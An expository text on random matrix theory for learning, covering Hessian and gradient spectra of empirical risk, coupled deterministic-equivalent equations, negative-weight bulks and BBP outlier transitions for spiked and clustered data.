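Stark and Dörnemann's bounds apply to $z$ at a fixed distance from the non-negative real axis, which is enough for ridge regression with a fixed penalty. Locating individual eigenvalues requires $z$ to approach the spectrum. Fan and colleagues let the imaginary part $\eta$ of $z$ shrink almost to $1/n$, about the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues, and bound the error in the Stieltjes transform by roughly $1/(n\eta)$. This requires a stronger version of the condition on quadratic forms: the deviation of $x^\top A x$ from its mean must be of order at most $\|A\|_F$, up to factors smaller than any power of $n$. Bounding $a^\top G b$ at the same scale requires a further condition on the higher-order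 dependence between features.

Cheng does not assume a fixed ratio of samples to dimension and lets $d$ be infinite, provided the variances have a finite sum, as they do for power-law spectra such as $t_j = j^{-1.2}$. The features must have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates or satisfy a comparable concentration property. Gaussian data with these power-law variances matched the sample spectrum of a ResNet-50's image features more closely than independent features at $\alpha = 4$ did.

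Without a fixed $\alpha$, $1/\alpha$ times an average becomes $1/n$ times a sum, and the equation is otherwise unchanged. After suitable rescaling, the error in the Stieltjes transform is of order $1/n$ times a power of $\log n$. For ridge regression, the error is of order $1/n$ in the variance and $1/\sqrt n$ in the bias, up to logarithms. These logarithmic factors can be large. For a power law, the proven factor is $(\log n)^{34}$, which is about $10^{27}$ at $n = 512$, so the theorem gives no useful bound at that size. The formulas are much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. In simulations with 2 to 128 samples, Cheng found visible discrepancies only near the lower edge, and only for small $n$.

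The infinite-dimensional theory also explains when a model can fit noisy labels exactly with little added test error. If the variances follow a power law, the spectrum of the $n\times n$ companion matrix stays spread out as $n$ grows, as it does in the proportional limit, and the noise term of minimum-norm regression persists. If the variances decay more slowly, as $1/(j(1+\log j)^{1+b})$ with $b>0$, the eigenvalues of the rescaled companion matrix concentrate at a single value. The many low-variance directions then act like a constant ridge penalty, and the noise term vanishes.

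Cheng's formulas also cover gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, where early stopping acts as the penalty. Neither early stopping nor a positive penalty always helps. In the simulations, the best ridge penalty was sometimes negative, depending on the spectrum, the sample size and the direction of the signal. For $t_j = j^{-1.05}$ and up to 512 samples, it was best never to stop.

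## What do the gradient and the Hessian look like at a fixed parameter?

For any loss other than the squared loss, the curvature weights differ from sample to sample. Stack the samples as the rows of an $n\times d$ matrix $X$ and put the weights $D_i = \ell''(x_i\cdot\theta, y_i)$ on the diagonal of an $n\times n$ matrix $D$. The Hessian of the empirical risk is then

$$H = \frac1n X^\top D X .$$

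The equations for sample covariance matrices do not cover this case, because the weights are unequal and, more problematically, depend on the features they multiply. In logistic regression, for example, a sample that the model classifies very confidently has almost no curvature weight, and that confidence depends on $x_i$.

The dependence is easy to remove if $\theta$ does not depend on the data, as with a random initialization or a parameter trained on other samples. Ben Arous and colleagues take the second approach, training by stochastic gradient descent and computing the Hessian on test data. A parameter fitted to the same samples needs a further argument, given later.

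### Most of each sample is independent of its weight

We start with uncorrelated Gaussian features and labels from a single-index model. The weight $D_i$ then depends on $x_i$ only through $x_i\cdot\theta$ and $x_i\cdot\theta^*$. We split $x_i$ into its projection onto the plane spanned by $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ and a remainder in the other $d-2$ dimensions. These two parts are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, so they are independent. Conditioning on the two inner products and the label therefore fixes the weight but leaves the remainder's Gaussian distribution unchanged.

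We can replace the part of each sample that lies in the plane with new Gaussian numbers independent of the weights. The resulting matrix $\tilde X$ has the same distribution as $X$ but is independent of $D$. The difference between $X^\top DX$ and $\tilde X^\top D\tilde X$ has rank at most four, because two dimensions come from the plane itself and two from the cross terms between the plane and the rest. Adding a matrix of rank four changes the number of eigenvalues below any given value by at most four. That is 0.4% of the spectrum when $d = 1{,}000$, and the share vanishes as $d$ grows. The bulk is therefore the same as if the weights were independent of the features.

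Liao and Mahoney (2021) used this argument in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models* to give the first precise account of these Hessians. Earlier analyses of neural network Hessians often assumed that the spectrum followed the Marchenko-Pastur law, Wigner's semicircle law (the limit for symmetric matrices with independent entries) or a mixture of the two. For correlated features $x_i=\Sigma^{1/2}g_i$, the argument is the same except that we condition on the components of $g_i$ along $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta^*$.

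The low-rank difference does matter in a few directions. For uncorrelated features, the population Hessian has curvature $\mathbb E[D_1]$ in every direction orthogonal to $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. Along $\theta$, the curvature is $\mathbb E[D_1r^2]$, where $r = x_1\cdot\theta/\|\theta\|$. If the weight $D_1$ tends to be large when $r^2$ is large, the loss curves more along $\theta$ than in those orthogonal directions. The Hessian can therefore have outlier eigenvalues even when the features have no special direction.

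### Two coupled equations

Since we may treat the weights as independent, the bulk follows from the earlier argument of removing one sample. Let $G=(H-zI)^{-1}$ be the resolvent. The Sherman-Morrison formula now carries the weight of the removed sample:

$$G x_i = \frac{G_{-i}\,x_i}{1+D_i\,\frac1n x_i^\top G_{-i}x_i} \approx \frac{G_{-i}\,x_i}{1+D_i\,\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac1n\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma G).$$

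Inserting this into $GH - zG = I$ and averaging gives $a\,G\Sigma - zG\approx I$, where $a$ is the average of $D_i/(1+D_i\delta)$ over the samples. The deterministic equivalent of the resolvent is therefore

$$G \approx (a\Sigma - zI)^{-1},$$

and $a$ and $\delta$ solve the coupled equations

$$a = \mathbb E\left[\frac{D_1}{1+D_1\delta}\right], \qquad \delta = \frac1n\mathrm{tr}\left[\Sigma\,(a\Sigma-zI)^{-1}\right] = \frac1\alpha\left\langle\frac{t}{a\,t-z}\right\rangle .$$

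The Stieltjes transform of the bulk is $m=\langle 1/(at-z)\rangle$. The bulk depends on the number of samples per dimension $\alpha$, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and the distribution of the weights. For products such as $b^\top Gb$ with $b$ along $\theta$ or $\theta^*$, the deterministic equivalent of $G$ needs a low-rank correction, which Liao and Mahoney also derive. This correction determines the outliers.

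With all weights equal to 1, $a = 1/(1+\delta)$, and we recover the generalized Marchenko-Pastur equation. With $\Sigma=I$, $\delta = m/\alpha$ and the pair reduces to

$$m = \left(\mathbb E\left[\frac{D_1}{1+D_1m/\alpha}\right]-z\right)^{-1}.$$

When both hold, this is the quadratic equation for the Marchenko-Pastur law.

For uncorrelated features the edges of the bulk again need only real numbers. Solving for $z$ gives

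$$z(\delta) = \mathbb E\left[\frac{D_1}{1+D_1\delta}\right]-\frac{1}{\alpha\delta},$$

and the edges are the values of $z$ at the points where the slope is zero:

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{D_1\delta}{1+D_1\delta}\right)^2\right] = \frac1\alpha .$$

With $\omega=-1/\delta$, this is the edge condition for a correlated Gaussian design, with the weights in place of the feature variances and $1/\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. This is because $X^\top DX$ and $D^{1/2}XX^\top D^{1/2}$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues when the weights are positive, and samples and features are swapped in the second matrix. So feature variances of 1 and 10 in equal shares split the bulk in two above 1.108 samples per dimension, while weights of 1 and 10 in equal shares split it only below 0.90.

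The second moment gives a quick measure of how far the weights move the spectrum from the Marchenko-Pastur law. For uncorrelated features, the eigenvalues have mean $\mathbb E[D_1]$ and variance $\mathbb E[D_1^2]/\alpha$. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yh})$, where $y=\pm1$ and $h=x\cdot\theta$, at a parameter of length 1, the weights have mean 0.207 and a standard deviation 22% of that. The eigenvalue variance is therefore only 5% larger than it would be with constant weights. Under the exponential loss $e^{-yh}$ with random labels, the weights are log-normal and the variance is 2.7 times what it would be with constant weights. Liao and Mahoney plotted both cases for 800 features and 6,000 samples. The logistic spectrum was almost indistinguishable from a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur law, while the exponential one looked nothing like it. They suggest that this resemblance explains why optimization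 methods designed for Marchenko-Pastur spectra had worked reasonably well on logistic regression. Other losses or correlated features destroy the resemblance.

The proof needs Gaussian features because it relies on uncorrelated parts being independent. In simulations with 800 features and 1,200 samples, the prediction also matched features with random signs and features with a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution.

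### Weights of both signs

If the loss is convex in the prediction, all weights and eigenvalues are nonnegative. With a non-convex loss, weights can be negative. For example, in phase retrieval with the loss $(y-h^2)^2/4$, where $y = (x\cdot\theta^*)^2$, the weight is $3(x\cdot\theta)^2-(x\cdot\theta^*)^2$. If $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the average weight is 2, but the weight is negative for exactly one third of the samples.

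With fewer samples than dimensions, the Hessian has as many negative eigenvalues as there are negative weights, and as many positive eigenvalues as there are positive weights. For example, if one third of the weights are negative and $\alpha=1/2$, then one sixth of the eigenvalues are negative, one third are positive and half are zero. With more samples, each direction averages over many weights, so the signs of the eigenvalues depend on the whole distribution of weights.

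The simplest case with an exact answer comes from a class of quadratic losses. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, study objectives whose curvature depends only on the labels, such as

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot\theta)^2 .$$

Suppose 80% of the labels are $+1$ and 20% are $-1$. The Hessian is $\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_ix_i^\top$ at every $\theta$. The population Hessian is 0.6 times the identity, apart from the directions that determine the labels, so with unlimited data the bulk has no negative eigenvalues.

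With limited data there can be many. The lower edge of the bulk is at zero when $z(\delta)=0$ and the edge condition both hold, and for these weights the solution is $\delta=1/3$, $\alpha=10$. Below ten samples per dimension (and above one), the bulk contains negative eigenvalues. At $\alpha=4$ it runs from $-0.36$ to $1.80$, and 11.6% of the eigenvalues are negative. For a general share $p<1/2$ of negative labels, the threshold is

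$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1-2\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

| Share of labels equal to $-1$ | Population curvature | Samples per dimension needed for a positive bulk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 10 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 99 |

The threshold tends to 2, not 1, as the share of negative labels goes to zero. To see why, suppose that only sample $i$ has a negative label. Subtracting $x_ix_i^\top/n$ from a positive definite matrix $S$ produces a negative eigenvalue exactly when $\frac1n x_i^\top S^{-1}x_i > 1$. For independent features, this quadratic form is close to $1/(\alpha-1)$, which exceeds 1 when $\alpha<2$.

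Krzakala and colleagues proved that the bulk converges for any bounded weights, including negative ones. They also showed that only the hidden directions can cause eigenvalues to separate above the bulk, so with scalar weights and $r$ hidden directions, at most $r$ eigenvalues remain at a fixed distance above the upper edge. The theorem also covers the Hessian of a general loss at a fixed $\theta$ when the features are uncorrelated and the weights are bounded, because the projection $x_i\cdot\theta$ can be treated as part of the label. In a single-index model, this Hessian has at most two outliers on each side of the bulk.

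### The gradient does not vanish where the population gradient does

The same conditioning gives the law of the gradient, $\nabla\hat R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i\ell'_i x_i$, where $\ell'_i$ is the slope of the loss at sample $i$. The slopes, like the weights, depend on the features only through the projections. Given the projections and labels, the gradient is a sum of independent Gaussian vectors with fixed coefficients, so it is itself Gaussian at every sample size. Its mean lies in the span of $\Sigma\theta$ and $\Sigma\theta^*$ and is close to the population gradient. Its covariance is

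$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E[\ell'^2]\;\Sigma$$

up to fluctuations and a matrix of rank two, since conditioning removes the noise along the two directions we already know.

Each coordinate of the noise is tiny, with a variance of order $1/n$. But there are $d$ coordinates, and their squares add up to something that does not shrink:

$$\|\nabla\hat R(\theta)\|^2 \;\approx\; \|\nabla R(\theta)\|^2 + \frac{\langle t\rangle}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E[\ell'^2] .$$

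For example, in logistic regression with coin-flip labels, the population risk is minimized at $\theta=0$, where its gradient is zero. At this point every slope is $\pm\frac12$ and every curvature weight is $\frac14$. For uncorrelated features and $\alpha=4$, the squared norm of the empirical gradient is $\frac14\cdot\frac14=\frac1{16}$, so its norm stays at 0.25 as $n$ and $d$ grow in this ratio. The Hessian is one quarter of the sample covariance matrix, so its bulk runs from 0.0625 to 0.5625.

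This gradient is large enough for training to lower the loss even though the labels are pure noise, so any improvement on the training set is overfitting. The logistic loss has curvature weights of at most $\frac14$, so the quadratic approximation at $\theta=0$ is an upper bound on the loss. The curvature along the gradient is 0.3125, and a single step of size 3.2 lowers the average training loss from 0.693 to at most 0.593.

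Suppose the labels do carry a signal and follow a logistic model whose true parameter $\theta^*$ has norm 1. At $\theta=0$ the population gradient points along $-\theta^*$ and has length 0.207, while the noise still has length 0.25 at $\alpha=4$. The first gradient descent step therefore has a cosine of 0.64 with $\theta^*$. At $\alpha=1$ the noise is twice as long, and the cosine drops to 0.38.

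Correlated features increase the noise and concentrate it in the directions of high variance. If half the variances are 1 and half are 10, the gradient norm with random labels rises from 0.25 to 0.59, and the high-variance half contributes 91% of the squared norm.

Correlations between features also change the average gradient. Tsironis and Moustakas work with parameters on the unit sphere, where only the gradient's component orthogonal to $\theta$ matters. With independent features, the component of $x$ orthogonal to $\theta$ is independent of $x\cdot\theta$. With correlated features, they split this component of $x$ into a part proportional to $x\cdot\theta$, pointing along the component of $\Sigma\theta$ orthogonal to $\theta$, and an independent remainder. If $\theta$ is an equal mix of a variance-1 and a variance-10 direction, the projection of $x$ onto $\theta$ has a correlation of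 0.82 with its projection onto the orthogonal direction in the same plane. So even without a hidden direction in the labels, the average gradient generally has a component orthogonal to $\theta$ unless $\theta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

### The gradient matrix

The gradient matrix, $\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i'^2x_ix_i^\top$, has the same form as the Hessian, with squared slopes as weights, so the coupled equations also give its bulk. At $\theta=0$ in two-class logistic regression, both sets of weights equal $\frac14$, so the two matrices are equal.

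Elsewhere the gradient matrix and the Hessian differ, even at the true parameter, where their population versions are equal. When $\theta=\theta^*$ has length 1, both sets of weights average 0.207, but a sample that the model gets badly wrong has a squared slope near 1, whereas no curvature weight exceeds $\frac14$. The second moments of the weights imply that the eigenvalues of the gradient matrix have a variance 61% larger than those of the Hessian at any $\alpha$. The empirical Fisher matrix is therefore an inaccurate substitute for the Hessian in the proportional limit, even for a well-specified model.

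Ben Arous and colleagues prove the corresponding result for data from several Gaussian clusters. For each single-class block of the Hessian or the gradient matrix, the bulk is the free multiplicative convolution of a Marchenko-Pastur law with the distribution of the weights. The expectation over weights also averages over the clusters. They too find that the two matrices have substantially different spectra.

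### Several neurons or classes

A network with $k$ hidden neurons, or a classifier with $k+1$ classes, has a parameter vector $\theta_j$ for each $j=1,\dots,k$. The loss on sample $i$ depends on the $k$ projections $x_i\cdot\theta_j$, and its second derivatives with respect to them form a $k\times k$ matrix $K_i$. The Hessian is a $dk\times dk$ matrix whose $(j,l)$ block is $\frac1n\sum_i (K_i)_{jl}\,x_ix_i^\top$.

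Removing one sample works as before, but the quadratic form $\frac1n x_i^\top G_{-i}x_i$ becomes a $k\times k$ matrix with one entry for each block of the resolvent. It concentrates around a deterministic matrix $\Delta$, which takes over the role of $\delta$. For uncorrelated features, Asgari and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is the only solution with positive definite imaginary part of

$$\alpha\Delta = (A - zI)^{-1}, \qquad A = \mathbb E\left[(I+K_1\Delta)^{-1}K_1\right],$$

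and that the Stieltjes transform of the full spectrum is $\frac{\alpha}{k}\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$. For $k=1$ this is the scalar equation. The same steps with correlated features give $\Delta = \frac1\alpha\langle t\,(tA-zI)^{-1}\rangle$.

The proof shows that, for $z$ at a fixed distance from the real axis, the finite-size matrix satisfies the equation up to an error of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$. The averaged spectrum converges uniformly over all possible values of the projections, which matters for counting stationary points because the projections there can be far from typical. If the risk includes a regularizer that acts on each parameter separately, its second derivatives add a diagonal matrix to the Hessian, and free additive convolution combines the two spectra. A ridge penalty shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount.

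Three-class logistic regression at zero parameters shows what the matrix version adds. Take one class as the reference, so that $k=2$. Each class has predicted probability $\frac13$, and every sample has the same curvature matrix,

$$K_i = \begin{pmatrix} 2/9 & -1/9\\ -1/9 & 2/9\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\frac13$ and $\frac19$. The Hessian's spectrum is then an equal mixture of two Marchenko-Pastur laws, one scaled by $\frac13$ and one by $\frac19$. At $\alpha=4$ they run from 0.083 to 0.75 and from 0.028 to 0.25, so they overlap. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is 27, three times the value for two classes.

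In that example one change of basis diagonalizes all the $K_i$ at once, and the matrix equation splits into scalar ones. A two-layer network does not generally allow this. Let the network compute $f=\sum_j a_j\sigma(x\cdot\theta_j)$ with fixed output weights $a_j$, and train it with the cross-entropy loss on labels 0 and 1. If $q$ is the predicted probability of label 1, then

$$(K_i)_{jl} = q(1-q)\,a_ja_l\,\sigma'(x_i\cdot\theta_j)\,\sigma'(x_i\cdot\theta_l) \;+\; \mathbf 1_{j=l}\,(q-y_i)\,a_j\,\sigma''(x_i\cdot\theta_j).$$

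The first term has rank one, and its direction changes from sample to sample, so the matrices for different samples do not commute. The second term can have either sign and makes the loss non-convex. This second term disappears when the network fits the label perfectly.

Krzakala and colleagues name non-commuting weights as one of the main obstacles to a rigorous theory. The blocks of the Hessian are strongly dependent because they all contain the same features. Krzakala and colleagues handle the edge of the bulk by comparing the matrix with an idealized operator from free probability. They prove that if the weights are $k\times k$ matrices and the labels depend on $r$ directions, at most $kr$ eigenvalues lie at a fixed distance above the bulk.

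### Which properties shape the Hessian

The equations let us trace each visible property of a Hessian spectrum to the data, the loss or the model that produced the labels. The classification below follows Liao and Mahoney's *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, which allows the features to have a non-zero mean $\mu$ and an arbitrary covariance.

| Feature of the spectrum | Cause | Example |
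|---|---|---|
| Bulk without an edge | Unbounded curvature weights | Exponential loss, plain phase retrieval |
| Several bulks | Groups of very different feature variances | Logistic loss with variances 1 and 4 |
| Negative eigenvalues in the bulk | Weights of both signs | Phase retrieval |
| Outlier on the right | Non-zero feature mean, or weights that grow with a squared projection | Logistic loss with $\mu\neq0$ |
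| Outlier on the left | Weights that shrink as a squared projection grows | Logistic loss with $\mu=0$ and long $\theta$ |

The bulk is bounded exactly when both the feature variances and the weights are bounded. The weights are bounded for the logistic loss, where they never exceed $\frac14$, but not for the exponential loss or for phase retrieval with the plain squared loss, even when the data and labels are well behaved. Unbounded weights make simulations misleading, because a single sample with a very large weight $D_i$ adds an eigenvalue of about $D_i/\alpha$, which can look isolated in a histogram from 800 dimensions. As $n$ grows, more samples have weights of that size, and the apparent outlier disappears into the bulk. To obtain a true outlier, one has to truncate the weights or apply a bounded function to them.

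Liao and Mahoney compared two feature covariances under the logistic loss, with 800 features and 6,000 samples. The Hessian had one bulk when half the variances were 1 and half were 2, and two bulks when half were 1 and half were 4. This agrees with the threshold for sample covariance matrices, since the logistic weights are nearly constant. Separating variances 1 and 2 requires 8.7 samples per dimension, separating 1 and 4 requires 2.4, and the simulation had 7.5. Liao and Mahoney show that unequal feature variances are enough to produce several bulks. Researchers had attributed the bulks seen in the Hessians of trained neural networks to the classes in the data, but several bulks alone are not evidence of class structure.

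Outliers in the Hessian's spectrum come from two sources, the mean of the features and the correlation between the weights and the projections. At $\theta=\theta^*=0$ in logistic regression, the population Hessian has curvature $\frac14(1+\|\mu\|^2)$ along $\mu$ and $\frac14$ in all other directions, so any outlier must lie to the right of the bulk. Correlation between the weights and the projections can produce outliers on either side.

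In logistic regression with zero-mean features, this second effect produces an outlier on the left. Samples with a large $|x\cdot\theta|$ contribute most to the curvature along $\theta$, but they have small weights because the model is confident about them. For $\|\theta\|=2$, the population curvature is 0.061 along $\theta$ and 0.151 in every other direction. With 800 features and 8,000 samples, Liao and Mahoney found a single eigenvalue below the bulk at this norm. The hidden direction $\theta^*$ has no effect here, since the second derivative of the logistic loss is the same for both labels. An outlier in a Hessian can therefore reflect the model's current parameter and contain no information about the signal.

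In phase retrieval, the Hessian contains information about the signal. When the parameter $\theta$ and the signal $\theta^*$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the population curvature is 8 along $\theta$, 0 along $\theta^*$ and 2 in every direction orthogonal to both. With the plain loss, the bulk of the spectrum extends to infinity on both sides, so neither $\theta$ nor $\theta^*$ can produce an eigenvalue outside it. The normalised loss of Maillard and colleagues gives the bulk a finite lower edge.

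Liao and Mahoney instead apply a bounded function to the weights at $\theta=\sqrt{2/3}\,\theta^*$, where each weight equals the label. The transformed weights grow with the squared projection onto $\theta^*$, and with 800 features and 4,000 samples an eigenvalue appears to the right of the bulk. The modified matrix is not the Hessian of the original loss, but its top eigenvector can serve as a starting point for gradient descent.

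## When does a single eigenvalue separate from the rest?

The standard model for studying outliers is the spiked covariance, in which every direction of feature space has the same variance except for a few with more. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) credits the model to Iain Johnstone. With unlimited data, any extra variance produces an isolated eigenvalue, but in the proportional limit a small excess does not.

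### A small determinant

Take a large random symmetric matrix $X$ with a known bulk, and add $s\,uu^\top$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $s>0$. For any $z$ that is not an eigenvalue of $X$, the determinant factorizes:

$$\det(X+s\,uu^\top - zI) = \det(X-zI)\,\left(1+s\,u^\top(X-zI)^{-1}u\right).$$

A new eigenvalue therefore appears exactly where the second factor vanishes. This replaces a $d\times d$ problem with a scalar equation. If $u$ points in a random direction relative to the eigenvectors of $X$, its squared component along each of them is about $1/d$. The quadratic form is then close to the Stieltjes transform $m(z)$, and the equation becomes

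$$m(z) = -\frac1s .$$

To the right of the bulk, $m$ is negative and rises towards zero as $z$ grows, so whether a solution exists depends on the value of $m$ at the edge. In a finite matrix, the quadratic form goes to minus infinity just above the largest eigenvalue, so there is always a solution. But in the limit, the density of a typical bulk falls to zero like a square root at its edge $b$, so $m(b)$ is finite. If $1/s$ is larger than $|m(b)|$, the limiting equation has no solution, and the largest eigenvalue of the finite matrix stays at the edge.

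Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) used this argument in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* to explain the transition for general bulks. They assume that $X$ and the added matrix are independent and that rotations do not change the distribution of one of them. For an added matrix of rank $r$, the scalar factor becomes the determinant of an $r\times r$ matrix. This matrix is diagonal in the limit, so whether one added direction produces a separate eigenvalue does not depend on the others.

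The new eigenvector is proportional to $(X-zI)^{-1}u$, and its squared overlap with $u$ tends to $1/(s^2m'(z))$. At a square-root edge $m'$ is infinite, so the overlap falls to zero as the eigenvalue reaches the bulk. For example, if $X$ follows the semicircle law on $[-2,2]$, the threshold is $s=1$, the outlier is at $s+1/s$ and the squared overlap is $1-1/s^2$.

### One direction with extra variance

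For a sample covariance matrix the extra variance multiplies the noise. Let $\Sigma = I+s\,uu^\top$, and let $W$ be the sample covariance of the uncorrelated Gaussian vectors $g_i$. The matrix $S=\Sigma^{1/2}W\Sigma^{1/2}$ has the same eigenvalues as $W(I+s\,uu^\top)$, and the same factorization gives

$$1+s\,u^\top(W-zI)^{-1}W\,u = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1+z\,m(z) = -\frac1s ,$$

where $m$ is the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko-Pastur law. Substituting this into the quadratic equation for $m$ gives the position of the outlier:

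$$z = (1+s)\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha s}\right).$$

At the upper edge of the bulk, $1+zm$ equals $-\sqrt\alpha$, so a solution to the right of the bulk exists only if

$$s > \frac{1}{\sqrt\alpha} .$$

A single eigenvalue separates from the rest at the BBP transition. *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) recounts its history. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved the transition for complex data and conjectured a similar one for real data. Baik and Silverstein established the limiting positions of the eigenvalues in 2006.

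The overlap follows from the deterministic equivalent for correlated features, which sets $u^\top G(z)u$ to $\omega/(z(t-\omega))$ for a direction $u$ with variance $t=1+s$. An outlier is a pole of this function, located where $\omega(z)=t$, and the size of the pole is the squared overlap between $u$ and the outlier's eigenvector $v$:

$$(u\cdot v)^2 = \frac{1-\frac{1}{\alpha s^2}}{1+\frac{1}{\alpha s}} .$$

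With four samples per dimension and $s=1$, the variance along $u$ is 2. The outlier sample eigenvalue is at $2\times1.25=2.5$, above the bulk edge at 2.25, and the squared overlap between its eigenvector and $u$ is $0.75/1.25=0.6$. The top sample eigenvector is therefore 39 degrees away from the true direction, and at this ratio of samples to dimension the angle does not shrink as the dimension grows.

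| Extra variance $s$ at $\alpha=4$ | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 2.25 (the edge) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 0.90 |

The outlier always lies above the true variance $1+s$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which the largest population eigenvalue is 2.5. At $\alpha=4$, the formula puts the corresponding sample eigenvalue at 2.92. An outlier close to the threshold is hard to recognize. At $s=0.6$ and the same $\alpha$, it is only 0.017 above the edge, while the largest eigenvalue of pure noise in 1,000 dimensions fluctuates by about 0.01.

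A direction with unusually low variance can separate too. At $\alpha=4$, any variance below 0.5 gives an eigenvalue below the bulk. For example, a variance of 0.25 gives an eigenvalue at 0.17, with squared overlap 0.83.

Suppose the other directions have unequal variances, and let $z(\omega)$ be the function used earlier to locate the edges of the bulk. A direction with variance $t$ produces an outlier only if $z$ is increasing at $t$, and the outlier sits at $z(t)$. For example, when half the other variances are 1, half are 10 and $\alpha=4$, a direction produces no outlier if its variance is between 0.62 and 1.39 or between 6.46 and 13.54. A direction with variance 12 therefore produces none, even though its variance is the largest. A direction with variance 3 produces one at 2.65, in the gap between the two parts of the bulk.

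### Data from several clusters

A Hessian's outlier eigenvalues can come from the data or, through the curvature weights, from the parameter. The 2025 paper by Ben Arous and colleagues treats both sources in one framework.

Each sample belongs to one of $k$ clusters, with probability $p_a$ for cluster $a$. A sample $x$ from cluster $a$ is the cluster mean $\mu_a$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $1/\tau$ in every coordinate. As $d$ grows, the means keep a fixed length while the noise vectors get longer. With $d=20{,}000$ and $\tau=3$, a typical noise vector is about 82 times as long as a mean of length 1. The model has a fixed number of parameter vectors $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$, and the loss depends on a sample only through its label and the inner products $x\cdot\theta_c$.

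Each diagonal block of the Hessian and of the gradient matrix again has the form $\frac1n X^\top DX$, and the weight $D_i$ depends on sample $i$ only through its cluster and its inner products with the parameters and means. Let $Q$ be the Gram matrix of the parameters and means, which contains all inner products among them. For a sample $x$ in cluster $b$, its inner products with these vectors are Gaussian, with mean equal to the column of $Q$ for $\mu_b$ and covariance $Q/\tau$. So $Q$ determines the distribution of the weights, and therefore the limiting spectrum.

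The bulk solves the scalar version of the earlier coupled equations for a feature covariance of $I/\tau$:

$$1+z\,m = \alpha\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{D\delta}{1+D\delta}\right],\qquad \delta=\frac{m}{\alpha\tau}.$$

The expectation runs over the clusters as well as the noise.

The outliers again come from a small determinant. Let $r$ be the number of parameters and means together. Split each sample into the vector $h_i$ of its $r$ coordinates in the space they span and a remainder $w_i$ in the other $d-r$ dimensions. The remainder is pure noise, independent of both $h_i$ and $D_i$. Eliminating those $d-r$ dimensions from the eigenvalue equation leaves an $r\times r$ matrix. It consists of the average of $D_ih_ih_i^\top$ minus a correction,

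$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}D_iD_j\,\left(w_i^\top G\,w_j\right)h_ih_j^\top ,$$

where $G$ is the resolvent of the Hessian restricted to the remainders. The terms with $i\ne j$ average out. For $i=j$, the Sherman-Morrison formula gives $\frac1n w_i^\top Gw_i\approx\delta/(1+D_i\delta)$. Combining the two parts gives

$$F(z)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{D}{1+D\delta}\,hh^\top\right],\qquad \det\left(zI-F(z)\right)=0 .$$

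The real solutions outside the bulk are the outliers. If a direction neither shifts the data nor influences the weights, its diagonal entry in $F$ is $z+1/m$, which never equals $z$, so the direction cannot produce an outlier. The number of outliers in each interval outside the bulk is therefore at most the dimension of the span of the parameters and means.

The equations also give the part of an outlier's eigenvector that lies in the span, since this part is a null vector of $zI-F(z)$. If $\hat u$ is this null vector scaled to length 1, the squared length of that part is $1/(1-\hat u^\top F'(z)\hat u)$.

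Ben Arous and colleagues proved these statements for any fixed $Q$ when the weights are bounded and rarely close to zero. The second condition excludes ReLU networks, because the activation has zero derivative for all negative inputs. It also excludes the gradient matrix of a model that fits every label exactly. The theorem covers one diagonal block at a time, not the full Hessian with its cross terms. It applies to the first-layer blocks of two-layer networks with smooth activations.

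### Logistic regression before training

The equations become explicit for logistic regression with $k$ classes, one per cluster, when the means are orthogonal unit vectors and the classes are equally common. The model has one parameter vector per class, and its predicted probability for class $c$ is

$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{x\cdot\theta_c}}{\sum_j e^{x\cdot\theta_j}} .$$

In block $c$, the Hessian weight is $\pi_c(1-\pi_c)$, and the gradient-matrix weight is $(1-\pi_c)^2$ for samples of class $c$ and $\pi_c^2$ for all others.

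At $\theta=0$ every probability is $1/k$, so every Hessian weight equals $(k-1)/k^2$. The bulk is a scaled Marchenko-Pastur law with edges

$$\frac{k-1}{k^2\,\tau}\left(1\pm\frac1{\sqrt\alpha}\right)^2 .$$

The noise has variance $1/\tau$, and the clusters add $1/k$ along each mean. Relative to the noise, the extra variance is $s=\tau/k$, and the outlier equation reduces to the BBP formula with this $s$. The means produce outliers when

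$$\tau > \frac{k}{\sqrt\alpha} .$$

With three classes and $\alpha=4$, the threshold is an inverse variance of 1.5. At $\tau=3$, $s=1$, so the spectrum is that of the worked example above multiplied by $2/27$. The bulk runs from 0.019 to 0.167, and there is an outlier of multiplicity three at 0.185. When classes have unequal shares, the threshold for class $a$ is $1/(p_a\sqrt\alpha)$, so rarer classes need a larger $\tau$ to produce an outlier. At $\alpha=4$, a class with a tenth of the data needs $\tau>5$.

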